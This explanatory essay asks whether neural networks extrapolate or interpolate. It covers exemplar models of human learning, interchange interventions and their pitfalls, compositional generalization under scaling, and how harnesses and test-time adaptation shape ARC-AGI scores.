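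Suppose ALM and EXAM both learn the squares of the whole numbers from 1 to 5 and then receive an input of 8. ALM outputs about 25, because its closest association is with 5. A simplified version of EXAM retrieves 16 for an input of 4 and 25 for 5, calculates a slope of 9, and extends that line to 8, which gives 52. The true square is 64. Lucas and colleagues report that when people are trained on a quadratic function, their average answers fall between the true curve and a straight line through the closest training points. In this example, that is between 52 and 64.

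EXAM matches human extrapolation on a variety of functions, but it can't account for people who extrapolate curves correctly or who learn two relationships at once. Continuing in a straight line is itself a rule, but EXAM applies that same rule to any set of examples and never stores a formula for the function it is learning.

This makes it harder to classify learners by how they extrapolate. In *Individual differences in learning and transfer*, McDaniel, Cahill and colleagues trained people on a function and then sorted them into exemplar learners and rule learners by how they extrapolated. They also found that working memory capacity was associated with these tendencies, which suggests that the groups differ in more than their test answers. But a person who learned a straight line the way EXAM does would extrapolate it well and be classed as a rule learner despite relying on stored examples,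 and defining a rule learner as anyone who extrapolates would only hide this possibility.

### What a fair test needs

A test counts as extrapolation only if it lies outside a known training range. The limited parity experiment with k = 32 shows that researchers should also check what the training data contain within that range. If the data don't determine the correct answer to a test question, failing it isn't evidence against either explanation.

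Researchers also need to choose the measure of similarity before they see the results. Otherwise, supporters of interpolation can explain any success by finding a space in which the test inputs lie close to the training inputs. *Learning Representations that Support Extrapolation* (Webb, Dulberg and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in which this choice matters.

They tested visual analogies, in which the change from the third object to the fourth must match the change from the first to the second. The objects were squares that varied in size, brightness and horizontal and vertical position, with 42 levels of each. The network trained on levels 1 to 7. One set of tests shifted these levels higher and higher, and another multiplied them by each whole number from 2 to 6. The network chose among seven answers, so guessing would score about 14%.

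The researchers compared an ordinary network with one that used temporal context normalization. For each part of the network's internal representation, this method subtracts the average value over the four objects in an analogy and divides by the spread of those values. If the sizes in one analogy are 1, 3, 2 and 4, and those in another are 31, 33, 32 and 34, subtracting the average gives −1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and 1.5 for both. Dividing by the spread also makes the results match when the sizes in one analogy are all three times those in the other.

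| Test | Ordinary network | With normalization |
|---|---|---|
| Trained levels | 94.8% | 99.1% |
| Nearest shifted levels | 23.9% | 77.0% |
| Furthest shifted levels | 16.7% | 61.6% |
| Levels multiplied by 2 | 20.9% | 77.8% |
| Levels multiplied by 6 | 16.7% | 48.7% |

The sizes in the second analogy are far outside the training range, but after normalization the analogy is identical to one inside it. The network normalized its learned representations, not the sizes themselves, so its test inputs didn't match the training inputs exactly, and its accuracy still fell. Webb and colleagues decided in advance to measure distance by the levels of the raw attributes. Their results therefore support the claim that the network extrapolated over those levels, but they don't exclude interpolation among normalized representations.

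Varying each dimension separately makes it easier to find the cause of a failure. Shifting and multiplying the levels gave different results at the greatest distance, which a single combined test would have hidden. However, the shifted squares differed in size, brightness and position at once, being larger, brighter and in a different place, so we can't tell from the overall scores which change reduced performance most. A test of nested arithmetic could avoid this problem by comparing expressions of equal length but different depth, then expressions of equal depth but different numbers of operands.

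Finally, researchers should work out from each explanation, before the test, how accuracy will decline with length. With exact column addition and unlimited precision, accuracy wouldn't decline. If an adder makes random errors in 0.45% of columns, its accuracy falls to about 98% at 5 digits, 91% at 20 and 64% at 100, almost the same as for the system that matches three-column windows. Researchers can still distinguish these two by where their errors occur. Random errors can occur in any column, while the window system's errors always follow a carry that passes through at least two columns.

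When a network trains on longer strings, errors caused by distance from the training examples should move to longer strings, while errors caused by rounding should stay at the same lengths if the network's method doesn't change. A similarity-based system whose accuracy isn't expected to decline at all, such as one whose kernel exactly matches the task's structure, would still pass all of these tests.

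### Commercial models

Because companies rarely disclose all their training data, outside researchers usually don't know the longest sums in it, how many examples there were of each length, or whether the company generated extra arithmetic problems for training. Without this information, they can't predict where accuracy should begin to fall. Yang, Veseli and colleagues say they didn't test large language models partly because the results depend strongly on training data, and also on the prompt's format.

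A model's training data probably contain few sums of 5,000-digit numbers, so success on such sums would be impressive. But failure could easily come from limited precision or a limit on the model's output length. Shorter sums avoid those limits but are more likely to fall within the training data.

Invented symbols make it less likely that the exact test appeared in training, but the task may still be familiar, with new labels. Training a model from scratch lets researchers fully control the data, but the system they study is much smaller. Yang, Veseli and colleagues cite *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* as evidence that the limits of C-RASP ultimately apply to large language models too, but they leave a precise test on regular languages for later work.

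## Whether looking inside the model settles the question

Different procedures can give the same answers, so researchers also look for evidence in how a system produces them. Before interpretability research existed, philosophers of language asked what such evidence would consist of. They were trying to work out what speakers know about a language whose rules they can't state. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language*, philosophers call this knowledge "tacit" because speakers can rarely say what they know and have little or no conscious access to it.

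### Evans's hundred sentences

In *Semantic theory and tacit knowledge*, the philosopher Gareth Evans (1981) imagined a language with 100 sentences, each combining one of ten names with one of ten predicates. Every sentence with the name "a" is about John, and every sentence with the predicate "F" is about being bald, so "Fa" means that John is bald. Someone who understands the whole language might know 100 separate facts, one for each sentence, or about twenty rules, one for each word. The person would give each sentence the same meaning in either case.

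Evans argued that the two speakers still differ, because their understanding has different causes. In the speaker with word rules, a single internal state helps explain why that person understands all ten sentences containing "a", while the other speaker has ten unrelated states. How someone learns and forgets can show which kind of speaker they are. If the speaker with word rules forgets "a", that person loses ten sentences at once, while the other speaker can forget one sentence and keep the other 99. If both learn an eleventh name from a single sentence, the speaker with word rules gains ten sentences and the other gains one.

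Wright (1986) describes a stronger view, in which speakers literally have beliefs about the rules and derive the meanings of sentences from them. Evans required only a set of dispositions, each with its own underlying state. His version is easier to apply to neural networks because it doesn't require a network to have beliefs.

Martin Davies refined the proposal in 1987, and Heal (1994) called his version the best account of tacit knowledge then available. He required the causes of a speaker's understanding to match the structure of the derivations in the theory. If the theory uses one rule to derive the meanings of both "Fa" and "Ga", the speaker's understanding of both must have a common cause corresponding to that rule.

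This standard can separate theories that differ by a single rule. A theory needs only twenty rules if the rule for each predicate also covers how to combine it with a name, or twenty-one if a separate rule covers the combination. A speaker with a separate state for that twenty-first rule could lose the ability to understand any of the 100 sentences and still know what every word refers to or describes.

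### Changing one component

Researchers can alter any part of a network, whereas they can't remove a single word from a person's memory. They can therefore turn Evans's and Davies's argument into a test by changing one component and checking whether the change affects every case that should use it and no others. Suppose a network has learned the 100 sentences, and a researcher changes the component for "a" so that it refers to James. If the network uses word rules, all ten sentences with "a" should now be about James, and the other 90 should stay the same.

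A negative result is hard to interpret, because some language models compensate when a researcher disables one of their components. A positive result is good evidence against a table of 100 separate answers, but it isn't evidence against interpolation. A kernel machine could represent each sentence by twenty coordinates, one for each word, and score similarity by counting shared words. If a researcher deleted the coordinate for "a", the machine could no longer distinguish John from anyone else in any of the ten sentences. The coordinate is a common cause of all ten answers, so the machine would pass the test even though it predicts by similarity.

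The test therefore shows whether different answers depend on a shared part. To find out what that part does, researchers need a more specific hypothesis about the steps that follow it.

### Interchange interventions on a two-step task

In causal abstraction, researchers hypothesize that a network implements a particular algorithm. They match each of the algorithm's intermediate variables to part of the network's activity, then test whether changing that part has the same effect as changing the variable.

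For example, the obvious way to compare two pairs of faces is to judge whether the faces in each pair match, then compare the two judgements. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a small hand-built network for this task in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. A smile is coded as 1 and a frown as 0, and two of the network's units handle the first pair. One unit subtracts the second face's value from the first's, the other does the reverse, and both replace negative results with zero. The two units' outputs are equal when the faces match and unequal otherwise.

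An interchange intervention tests whether these units hold the first judgement:

1. Choose a base input, such as smile, frown, smile, smile. The two units have the values 1 and 0.
2. Choose a source input, such as smile, smile, smile, frown. The two units now have the values 0 and 0.
3. Run the network on the base input again, but overwrite the two units with their values from the source.
4. Make the same replacement in the algorithm, and compare its answer with the network's.

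| | First pair | Second pair | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base input | differ | match | no |
| Source input | match | differ | no |
| Base with the first judgement from the source | match | match | yes |

Both original answers are "no", but the algorithm predicts "yes" after the replacement, so the network couldn't produce that answer by copying either original one. Researchers repeat the procedure with many pairs of inputs and report how often the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts, which is called the interchange intervention accuracy.

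Trained networks rarely store a variable in dedicated units. When Geiger and colleagues studied a network that had learned this kind of task, they found no set of units that matched the algorithm. They found a match after rotating the activation space, which means describing the same activity along different axes. The alignment map is the function that converts activations into the new coordinates. To intervene, researchers convert the activations, replace some of the new coordinates, and convert the result back. Distributed alignment search uses gradient descent to find a map with high accuracy.

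Geiger, Harding and Icard claim that what it is for a network to implement an algorithm is for interventions on the network to have the same effects as interventions on the algorithm, under some suitable translation of the network's states. On this view, whether a network runs an algorithm depends on its internal causal structure, and Evans and Davies thought something similar about speakers.

Their account depends heavily on which translations are suitable, as one of their own examples shows. In it, a machine works out the final answer directly from all four faces. It also records whether the first two faces match, but never uses the record. Anyone with the record and the answer can infer whether the second pair matches, because an answer of yes means that either both pairs match or neither does. A map can therefore translate the record and the answer into the algorithm's two judgements.

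The corresponding interventions on the machine are elaborate. Making it act as if the first pair matched requires setting the record and also rewiring the answer so that it depends only on the last two faces. But these interventions exist, so the machine implements the two-step algorithm under that translation. Geiger, Harding and Icard are inclined to accept this, though they add that not every true claim of implementation explains much.

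### Any network, any algorithm

Putnam (1988) and Searle (1992) raised a similar worry. They argued that if implementing a program only requires some mapping from physical states to the program's states, ordinary objects implement far too many programs. Many philosophers replied that the mapping must also match the causal relations between the physical states. Causal abstraction meets that demand, but it faces a stronger version of the same worry.

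Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with no limit on the alignment map, any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm for its task. They make five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as finite strings of text can.
- Every layer preserves enough information to identify the input.
- Some setting of each layer's activations would produce each possible output.
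- The network has enough units, suitably arranged, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, this works because a sufficiently complicated map can perform the algorithm's computation itself. It can identify the input from the activations, calculate what the algorithm would output after the replacement, and produce new activations that make the network give that answer.

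The experiments go beyond the theorem, because some of the networks couldn't do the task. The task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records the order in which the two names recur. The researchers used a flexible map to match this algorithm to Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The match was perfect even for untrained models, whose weights were random.

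Training a map was harder than the theorem might suggest. On a version of the two-pair task, the researchers also tried an algorithm that copies the first item and then computes the answer in one step. Its interchange accuracy stayed near 50% with every type of map. The information was present in the network, but they think their most flexible map was too small to use it.

The most damaging result in the paper is the perfect score for untrained models. A perfect score is supposed to be evidence that the network runs the algorithm, but these networks had learned nothing, so the map must have supplied the missing computation.

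### Many explanations of one small network

Even without such complicated maps, several explanations can fit the same network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three units each that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. One can compute XOR as "either but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first", and these methods have different intermediate steps.

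The researchers first looked for circuits, parts of the network that still give the right answers when everything else is removed, and found 85 that did so perfectly. For each circuit, they counted the ways to interpret its units as logical operations consistent with their activity, and found about 536 on average. They then started instead from two candidate algorithms and searched for places in the network where interchange interventions matched perfectly. Both algorithms fitted, in a total of 159 ways.

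The median number of circuit interpretations per network rose from 38 to 910,000 as the width of the hidden layers grew from two units to five. Whenever the researchers found one circuit interpretation of a network, they found at least one more.

These totals overstate how many different algorithms there are, because the same algorithm in two places counts twice. XOR also has only four basic inputs, which rule out few explanations. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on several logical functions at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four functions. The problem might therefore be milder for networks that do many things, but the researchers found no sign that size alone removes it. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

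An explanation also may not have to be unique. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which start from different basic quantities but make the same predictions. Someone who only wants to predict or control a network can use whichever explanation works. But a claim that a network uses one procedure rather than another needs evidence that favors that procedure. A perfect interchange score isn't enough, because it is consistent with both XOR algorithms.

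### Parasite features

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that even linear maps can produce a spurious match, so allowing only simple maps, a natural response to the theorem, does not rule such matches out. The problem arises when one direction in activation space separates the inputs and an unrelated direction controls the output. A map can join the two and make it look as if the first controls the second.

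Their thought experiment uses a language model that correctly chooses "is" or "are" according to whether the subject is singular. Someone adds a neuron that records whether the subject is a man or a woman but connects to nothing, so it has no effect on the model. An interchange intervention can still make gender appear to control the verb.

To see how, suppose the model has two coordinates. The first is the unused gender neuron, which is −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman". The second controls the verb, which is "is" for negative values and "are" for positive ones. Both words are singular, so "man" can be (−1, −0.5) and "woman" can be (1, −0.5). If we take the axis halfway between the two coordinate axes and replace the position of "man" along it with that of "woman", the result is (0, 0.5). The second coordinate is now positive, so the model produces "are", although it never used gender to choose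 a verb.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues found such a feature in a real language model, Pythia-1B, by training a map to make the subject's gender control the verb's number. Gender doesn't determine verb number in English, so they also tested a more plausible hypothesis, that Llama 3.1-8B represents whether to carry a one when adding two-digit numbers. If it does, replacing the carry variable for 27 + 64, which needs a carry, with the one from 18 + 11, which doesn't, should change the model's answer from 91 to 81.

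Earlier work had failed to find this variable using rotations alone. The researchers allowed slightly more freedom by following the rotation with a linear adjustment in two dimensions, and found a map that worked much better. But within those two dimensions, the direction that separated sums with a carry from sums without one was at right angles to the direction that moved the answer up or down by ten. For whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, which is a genuine feature, the direction that separates the two cases could line up with the direction that changes the output.

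The researchers also removed the two dimensions from the model's activations. Accuracy on two-digit sums was 98.8%, compared with 99.1% for the intact model and about the same when they removed two random dimensions instead. Llama could add almost as well without the supposed carry variable. The model might have compensated for the loss, so this result isn't conclusive by itself, but the geometry points the same way. In further experiments, a similar map could use the presence of a carry to shift the answer by amounts other than ten, even though such shifts have nothing to do with carrying.

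These results mean that researchers can't use a high interchange score to decide between the rival accounts of how language models add. They don't show that Llama adds without carrying, since it could represent the carry in some other form.

### Restricting the map

Sutter, Minder and colleagues' own results offer some support for simple maps. As the largest Pythia model learned to complete the sentences about two people, the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's performance. The most flexible maps scored nearly 100% throughout, including before training. The linear maps' accuracy is more informative because it changed as the network learned. However, the researchers say they can't formalize this intuition, and the linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model.

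Any restriction also risks excluding a real mechanism. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite small recurrent networks, trained to repeat a sequence of symbols, that encode each symbol as a direction and its position in the sequence as a magnitude. When a symbol occurs twice, both occurrences lie along the same line, so linear maps can't separate them. A researcher who allowed only linear maps would wrongly conclude that the network had no separate record of each position.

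Simplicity can also be a reason to prefer one algorithm over another. Suppose a network correctly classifies pairs of faces as matching or not, except for one combination that it wrongly classifies as a match. An algorithm that includes this exception fits the network perfectly. The same algorithm without the exception fits slightly less well, but it lets us call the network's output a mistake. Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest that the simpler algorithm may be the better explanation, partly because it may predict more about new cases.

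### Requiring the match to hold on new inputs

Working on new inputs is a stricter test of a map than fitting the inputs it was trained on. When Sutter, Minder and colleagues trained a flexible map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names, the match broke down. They describe the perfect match in their theorem as a form of extreme overfitting, and think tests on new inputs should be central to this kind of analysis.

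Geiger, Harding and Icard treat generalization as part of what separates a good explanation from a merely correct one. A child who compares pairs of faces by the two-step algorithm should also be able to compare arrows pointing up or down, once they can tell the arrows apart, because only the input to the first step changes. They cite a 2025 study by Huang and colleagues in which finding such variables inside language models, using only linear maps, helped to predict how the models would behave on altered versions of a task. One example task is judging whether a price lies between two limits, and an altered version might change the currency from Canadian dollars to Turkish lira.

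Sutter, Yao and colleagues tested their parasitic maps on examples held out of training, and the maps still worked. New sums of the same kind did not expose the problem. Researchers therefore need to test a map on inputs that change something it could have relied on, as the new names did. They also need to check separately whether the network uses the part the map has found.

### Comparing networks without naming an algorithm

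Another approach avoids choosing an algorithm in advance. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, test whether two networks solve a task the same way without describing what that way is. They proceed in three steps:

1. Find components of a network that play no causal role in the task, and alter them. The result is a variant that should still use the same algorithm.
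2. Measure how closely one network's activations resemble another's after the best linear conversion between them.
3. Check whether the first network resembles its own variant more than it resembles the second network. If this happens only about half the time, over many variants and in both directions, treat the two networks as equivalent.

They tried this on networks that judge whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six methods by hand, four based on sorting the list and two on counting, and made 100 network variants of each. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate. On a scale where 1 means two sets of networks are indistinguishable by this comparison, the sorting methods averaged 0.43 with each other but only 0.01 with the counting methods.

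This is good evidence that the measure can detect differences in procedure between networks that behave almost identically. Among language models, it also grouped the Pythia models together and separated them from GPT-2, as earlier studies of their circuits had suggested. But those tests started from the circuits in the earlier studies, and Méloux and colleagues' results suggest that a network may have more than one valid circuit. The method also measures resemblance after a linear conversion, and Sun and Toneva say that equivalence makes sense only relative to a chosen level of detail. Although they avoid naming the algorithm, they still have to choose a space in which to compare the networks.

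### Whether the choice of space returns

The dispute about interpolation raises the same problem. Researchers who can choose any measure of similarity can make every accurate network look like an interpolator, just as those who can choose any alignment map can make almost every network appear to run almost any algorithm. In both cases, the function they choose can itself contain the procedure they attribute to the network.

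Restricting the map brings back the choice of space, since allowing only rotations assumes that the algorithm's variables lie along straight directions in activation space. But the choice is no longer arbitrary, because each layer mainly takes weighted sums of the previous layer's activations and can therefore easily use a variable that lies along a straight direction. Experiments can also provide evidence against a particular choice, as removing Llama's supposed carry variable did.

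Researchers could test interpolation the same way by treating it as a candidate algorithm. Literally comparing an input with every training example requires one intermediate variable for each similarity score. The modular addition network that Nanda and colleagues studied trained on about 3,800 pairs, but its hidden layer had only 512 neurons. Causal abstraction requires separate coordinates for separate variables, so that layer couldn't hold all the scores at once. Inspection therefore gives a reason to reject this version of interpolation, just as it does for a table of memorized answers.

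Looking inside the model doesn't exclude a version of interpolation that compares the new input with one stored point for each of the 113 possible answers, as the last step of the Fourier algorithm does. If a researcher replaced the summed angle for one pair of inputs with that for another, both accounts would predict the same change in the answer, because the summed angle is both the algorithm's intermediate state and the position from which the interpolator finds the closest match.

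## What each explanation predicts as models and data grow

Researchers can also compare what each explanation predicts will happen when a network gets more training data or parameters, since inspecting a trained network may not distinguish between the two.

### Predictions for one task

Shift ciphers provide a simple example. In 2024, Chollet told Patel that language models could decode shifts of three or five, which are common online, but would fail with an arbitrary shift such as nine. He concluded that they had memorized particular cases of the algorithm and not its general form. Suppose a model can decode only shifts of 3 and 13, and researchers change its training in one of three ways:

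| Change | Coverage explains success | The model learns an algorithm | The two are one explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add messages with a shift of 9 | Shift 9 improves, but shift 8 doesn't | All shifts improve together once the model has the algorithm | All shifts improve as the model's letter vectors come closer to forming a circle |
| Add messages with a shift of 3 | No other shift improves | No other shift improves unless the model finds the algorithm | Other shifts improve only if the letter vectors rearrange |
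| Add parameters but no data | Little changes | Accuracy may jump if the smaller model had no room for the algorithm | Accuracy changes only if the letter vectors rearrange |

The coverage predictions follow from the strict definition. Changing only the letter or only the shift always changes the decoded letter, so no letter-shift pair can substitute for another. Training therefore has to include all 26 letters with a shift of 9.

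The most useful measurement is accuracy on shift 8 after researchers add messages with a shift of 9. An improvement would count against coverage, but it would fit the other two columns, because every shift works once the letters form a perfect circle. Researchers could also measure the circle at several stages of training and check whether accuracy improves as the circle does. But accuracy could also improve gradually if the model were learning an algorithm with imprecise steps.

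If a network fails before it is given the new data, that is consistent with all three columns. Even a network that learns an algorithm needs data to learn it from, and the networks that grokked had to be trained on a large enough share of the operation table.

### Size and variety

Several experiments support the prediction that extra parameters alone help little. Chang and colleagues found that the amount of data needed grew at a similar rate for small and large networks. Pruthi and colleagues saw similar trends on new sequences of functions when they replaced their three-layer transformers with twelve-layer ones. *A Survey on Compositional Generalization in Applications* describes a 2022 study by Qiu and colleagues, in which models translated sentences into formal representations. Larger fine-tuned models generally did no better on new combinations than smaller ones, and sometimes did worse.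 Larger models did do better than smaller ones when the examples were in the prompt, but smaller fine-tuned models still beat them.

A larger model can still need less data. Chollet accepted Patel's point that larger models learn from fewer examples, and attributed this to their larger stock of reusable parts. This is compatible with the result from Chang and colleagues, since one network can need less data than another at every stage while the amount each needs grows at the same rate.

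The variety of the data often matters more than its quantity. *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025) describes a simulated robot that learned commands made of a verb, an adjective and a noun, always training on a third of the possible commands. With 17 words, it succeeded on 85.1% of the commands it hadn't trained on, but with 11 words, only 29%. The smaller vocabulary also reduced the number of training commands from about 60 to 16, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the variety of words from the effect of the number of combinations.

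### When features add

In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) controlled these factors more carefully. They trained image networks to name two properties of an object, such as its colour and shape. Each property had n possible values, and each value appeared in training with k values of the other property. The networks then had to name both properties in combinations they had never seen.

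With three values per property and two training combinations for each value, accuracy was near 100% on familiar combinations and usually much lower on new ones. For coloured digits, accuracy at naming the digit fell by about 78%. Increasing either the number of values or the number of training combinations per value improved the results, but replacing the main network with a transformer did not.

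Another experiment used four times as many images of the same combinations, and accuracy on new combinations still fell by 60 to 80%. But each value appeared in only one combination. If every red object is a circle and every circle is red, nothing in the training data determines whether a label refers to colour or shape. More images of red circles can't resolve that, whatever the network's mechanism. The result shows that more images can't make up for a lack of varied combinations, but it doesn't favour interpolation over algorithm learning.

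The researchers also examined the networks' representations. A representation is linearly factored if the vector for each combination is the sum of a vector for its colour and a vector for its shape. Suppose the vectors for three training combinations are:

- red circle: (3, 1)
- blue circle: (1, 1)
- blue square: (1, 4)

The vector for a red square must then be (3, 1) − (1, 1) + (1, 4) = (3, 4), even if the training data contained no red squares.

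Uselis and colleagues prove that if the representation has this form and the property vectors are sufficiently independent, two combinations per value are enough to classify every other combination perfectly. With ten colours and ten shapes, 20 combinations would determine the other 80. The 20 must also be connected through shared colours and shapes. If red and blue appear only with circles and squares, and the other colours appear only with the other shapes, adding and subtracting the 20 representations cannot produce the one for a red triangle.

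The theorem assumes the structure that the network has to learn, and learning it took far more than two combinations per value. The researchers found three stages:

| Share of combinations in training | Representation | Accuracy on new combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | Properties hard to decode | About chance |
| 25 to 75% | Properties decodable, additive structure starting to form | 60 to 80% |
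| Over 75% | Sums account for over 80% of the variation | Over 90% on most datasets |

These accuracies are optimistic, because the researchers chose the best version of each network by its score on the test set.

The results fit the third prediction, since accuracy rose with how structured the representation was. However, the researchers measured that structure on all combinations, including the new ones. A network that puts a red square in the wrong place in its representation will score badly on both structure and accuracy, so the two measures partly overlap.

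A test of pretrained models avoids some of this overlap. The researchers estimated the colour and shape vectors from two combinations per value, then used them to classify the rest. CLIP, OpenAI's model that links images with text, did best on colours, and Meta's DINOv2 did best on shapes. The best model exceeded 90% on at least one property in every dataset, but none was perfect. Classifiers trained on these models' representations kept improving with more combinations.

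Scaling worked better in experiments by Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), where larger networks and more data led to success on new combinations of task parts, provided that the training tasks covered the space of possible tasks well enough. When networks succeeded, a linear decoder could recover the task parts from their hidden activations. Pruthi and colleagues relate this coverage condition, known as connected support, to their own measure of module coverage.

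Coverage and representation therefore seem to explain different stages. Training on varied combinations leads a network to represent colour and shape separately, and this representation lets it handle combinations missing from the data. One can describe the trained network either as interpolating in an additive space or as running a procedure that identifies each property independently.

### The ARC scores

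Chollet built the ARC benchmark, now called ARC-AGI, to resist this kind of preparation. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test taker has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, and the rules need only basic concepts such as objects, counting and symmetry.

In the 2024 interview, Chollet was "pretty skeptical" that a language model would score 80% within a year. He added that a high score would mean less if the model had trained on millions of similar puzzles. That December, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% within the cost limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation, according to Chollet's announcement, quoted in Willison (2024). GPT-4o had scored 5% earlier that year. OpenAI had trained o3 on the public training puzzles, but Chollet described its ability to adapt to new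 tasks as unprecedented among GPT models.

ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, has harder puzzles of the same kind. Scores reported by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, rose from 3.0% in May 2025 to 37.6% in December and 92.5% in July 2026. The forum post *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* cited the 3.0% score as evidence against human-level AI arriving soon.

ARC-AGI-3 replaced the grids with small games that come without instructions. Players have to discover the controls, the rules and the goal. The best scores were below 1% when it came out in March 2026, and the later scores in this table come from the foundation's Standard harness, the software that connects every model to the games in the same way:

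| Model | Date in 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | March | 0.37% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% |

These scores depend on how efficiently a model plays, not only on how many games it wins. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the score for a level is the human's number of actions divided by the model's, squared and capped at 100%. A model that finishes a level in three times as many actions as the human scores 11%, so it can raise its score sharply by becoming more efficient, without solving any new games.

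### Practice on similar puzzles

Coverage could explain part of the rise if the training data contained similar puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI systems reason well only in domains that their training covered. The team that won the foundation's 2025 contest scored 24% on fully private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and relied heavily on generated training data.

Commercial models also appear to have seen the format of ARC puzzles before. *ARC Prize 2025 refinement loops drive AI reasoning progress* (2025) reports that models used the correct colours for the puzzles without being told them. A model receives the puzzles as grids of digits, so it must have learned elsewhere which colour each digit represents. However, knowing that 2 means red doesn't reveal the rule of a new puzzle.

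Training on many puzzles may not be enough unless the model also adapts to each new one. Chollet told Patel about a small model that Jack Cole trained on millions of generated puzzles. It scored about 35% on the first benchmark when Cole also fine-tuned it on each test puzzle's examples. Without that step, Chollet said, such a model scored only 1 or 2%.

### Search at test time

Systems can also try out rules while solving a puzzle. Chollet guessed that o3 searched through many possible chains of reasoning. In some other systems, a language model proposes programs, runs them on the puzzle's examples and revises those that fail. One such method, from the company Poetiq, raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54% and the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31.

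The network's weights were the same in both cases, so neither more training data nor more parameters can explain the gain. A program found this way can be an exact algorithm for the puzzle even if the network proposed it by combining familiar fragments. Interpolation could then explain how the system found the program, and the program would explain the answer.

CompressARC's performance is harder to explain by coverage. The network has only 76,000 parameters, starts from random weights for each puzzle and trains on that puzzle alone, so it has no earlier puzzles to interpolate between. It still solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles. However, its architecture includes some useful built-in structure, and 20% is far below the scores of large models, so its result doesn't show how those models succeed.

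The Decoder's *Francois Chollet on the end of scaling* reports that GPT-4.5 reached only about 10% on ARC, despite being much larger than its predecessors. Chollet attributes the much bigger jump in scores that began in 2024 to adaptation at test time.

### What the harness contributes

The harness also determines what information carries over from one move to the next. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the harness kept the model's earlier reasoning and summarized long histories instead of cutting them off. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would have scored 48%.

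Astra gained even more from a harness that used OpenAI's memory features. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives its best score as 99.9% with that harness, compared with 62.7% on the Standard harness. With reasoning set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% with the memory features and 35.2% without them.

The weights were identical, so these differences are not evidence about what Astra learned in training. The Standard harness allows the fairer comparison between models, and with it the score still rose from 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 62.7% for Astra. A harness can also contain the solution itself. The Decoder reports that Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on one game with a harness people had designed for it, and 0% on an unfamiliar game.

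### What the games reveal about method

Recordings of the games are better evidence of a model's method than its scores are. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 attempts by two models that scored below 1%. The models often mistook a new game for a familiar one, such as Tetris or Breakout, because part of the screen looked similar. They then wasted moves on controls that would have made sense in the familiar game. We would expect these errors from generalization by overall resemblance.

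Opus 4.7 once finished the first level of a game in 37 actions despite a mistaken theory that clicking teleported its character. The second level required pushing objects and matching shapes, and the model never recovered from that mistake. Finishing the first level was therefore poor evidence that it had found the rule.

Astra, by contrast, wrote short symbolic notes about object positions, the effects of each control and its planned moves. With the memory features, it used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. Its repeated success on later levels suggests that it found rules it could reuse, since a match with one familiar game would not explain that success. The notes are weaker evidence about its internal mechanism, because a model can write down a rule but choose its moves some other way.

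### How Chollet and his critics read the rise

Chollet has interpreted rising scores in two ways. In a 2026 *Fast Company* interview quoted in *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) News and Discussions*, an online forum thread, he called the companies' approach to the earlier puzzles "preemptive brute forcing", an attempt to guess every possible task in advance. He expected them to do the same with ARC-AGI-3, at greater cost. But according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*, he also told *Fast Company* that rapid improvement on ARC-AGI-3 would be real progress towards general intelligence.

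The two statements are compatible only if we can tell brute forcing from real progress, and we can't do that from the score alone. In 2024, Patel similarly objected that Chollet called a model's behaviour interpolation whenever the model handled something new. Chollet replied that interpolation can't handle every kind of novelty. He also said that children who learn to add are memorizing a program, so he and Patel partly disagreed about what to call a learned algorithm.

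After Astra's result, the foundation said the model had met the benchmark's challenge of working out how unfamiliar environments behave. It called this meaningful progress towards generalization but did not claim that Astra had general intelligence, because the games are small and follow fixed rules. OpenAI said Astra had saturated the benchmark. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objected to comparing Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because the scores came from different harnesses.

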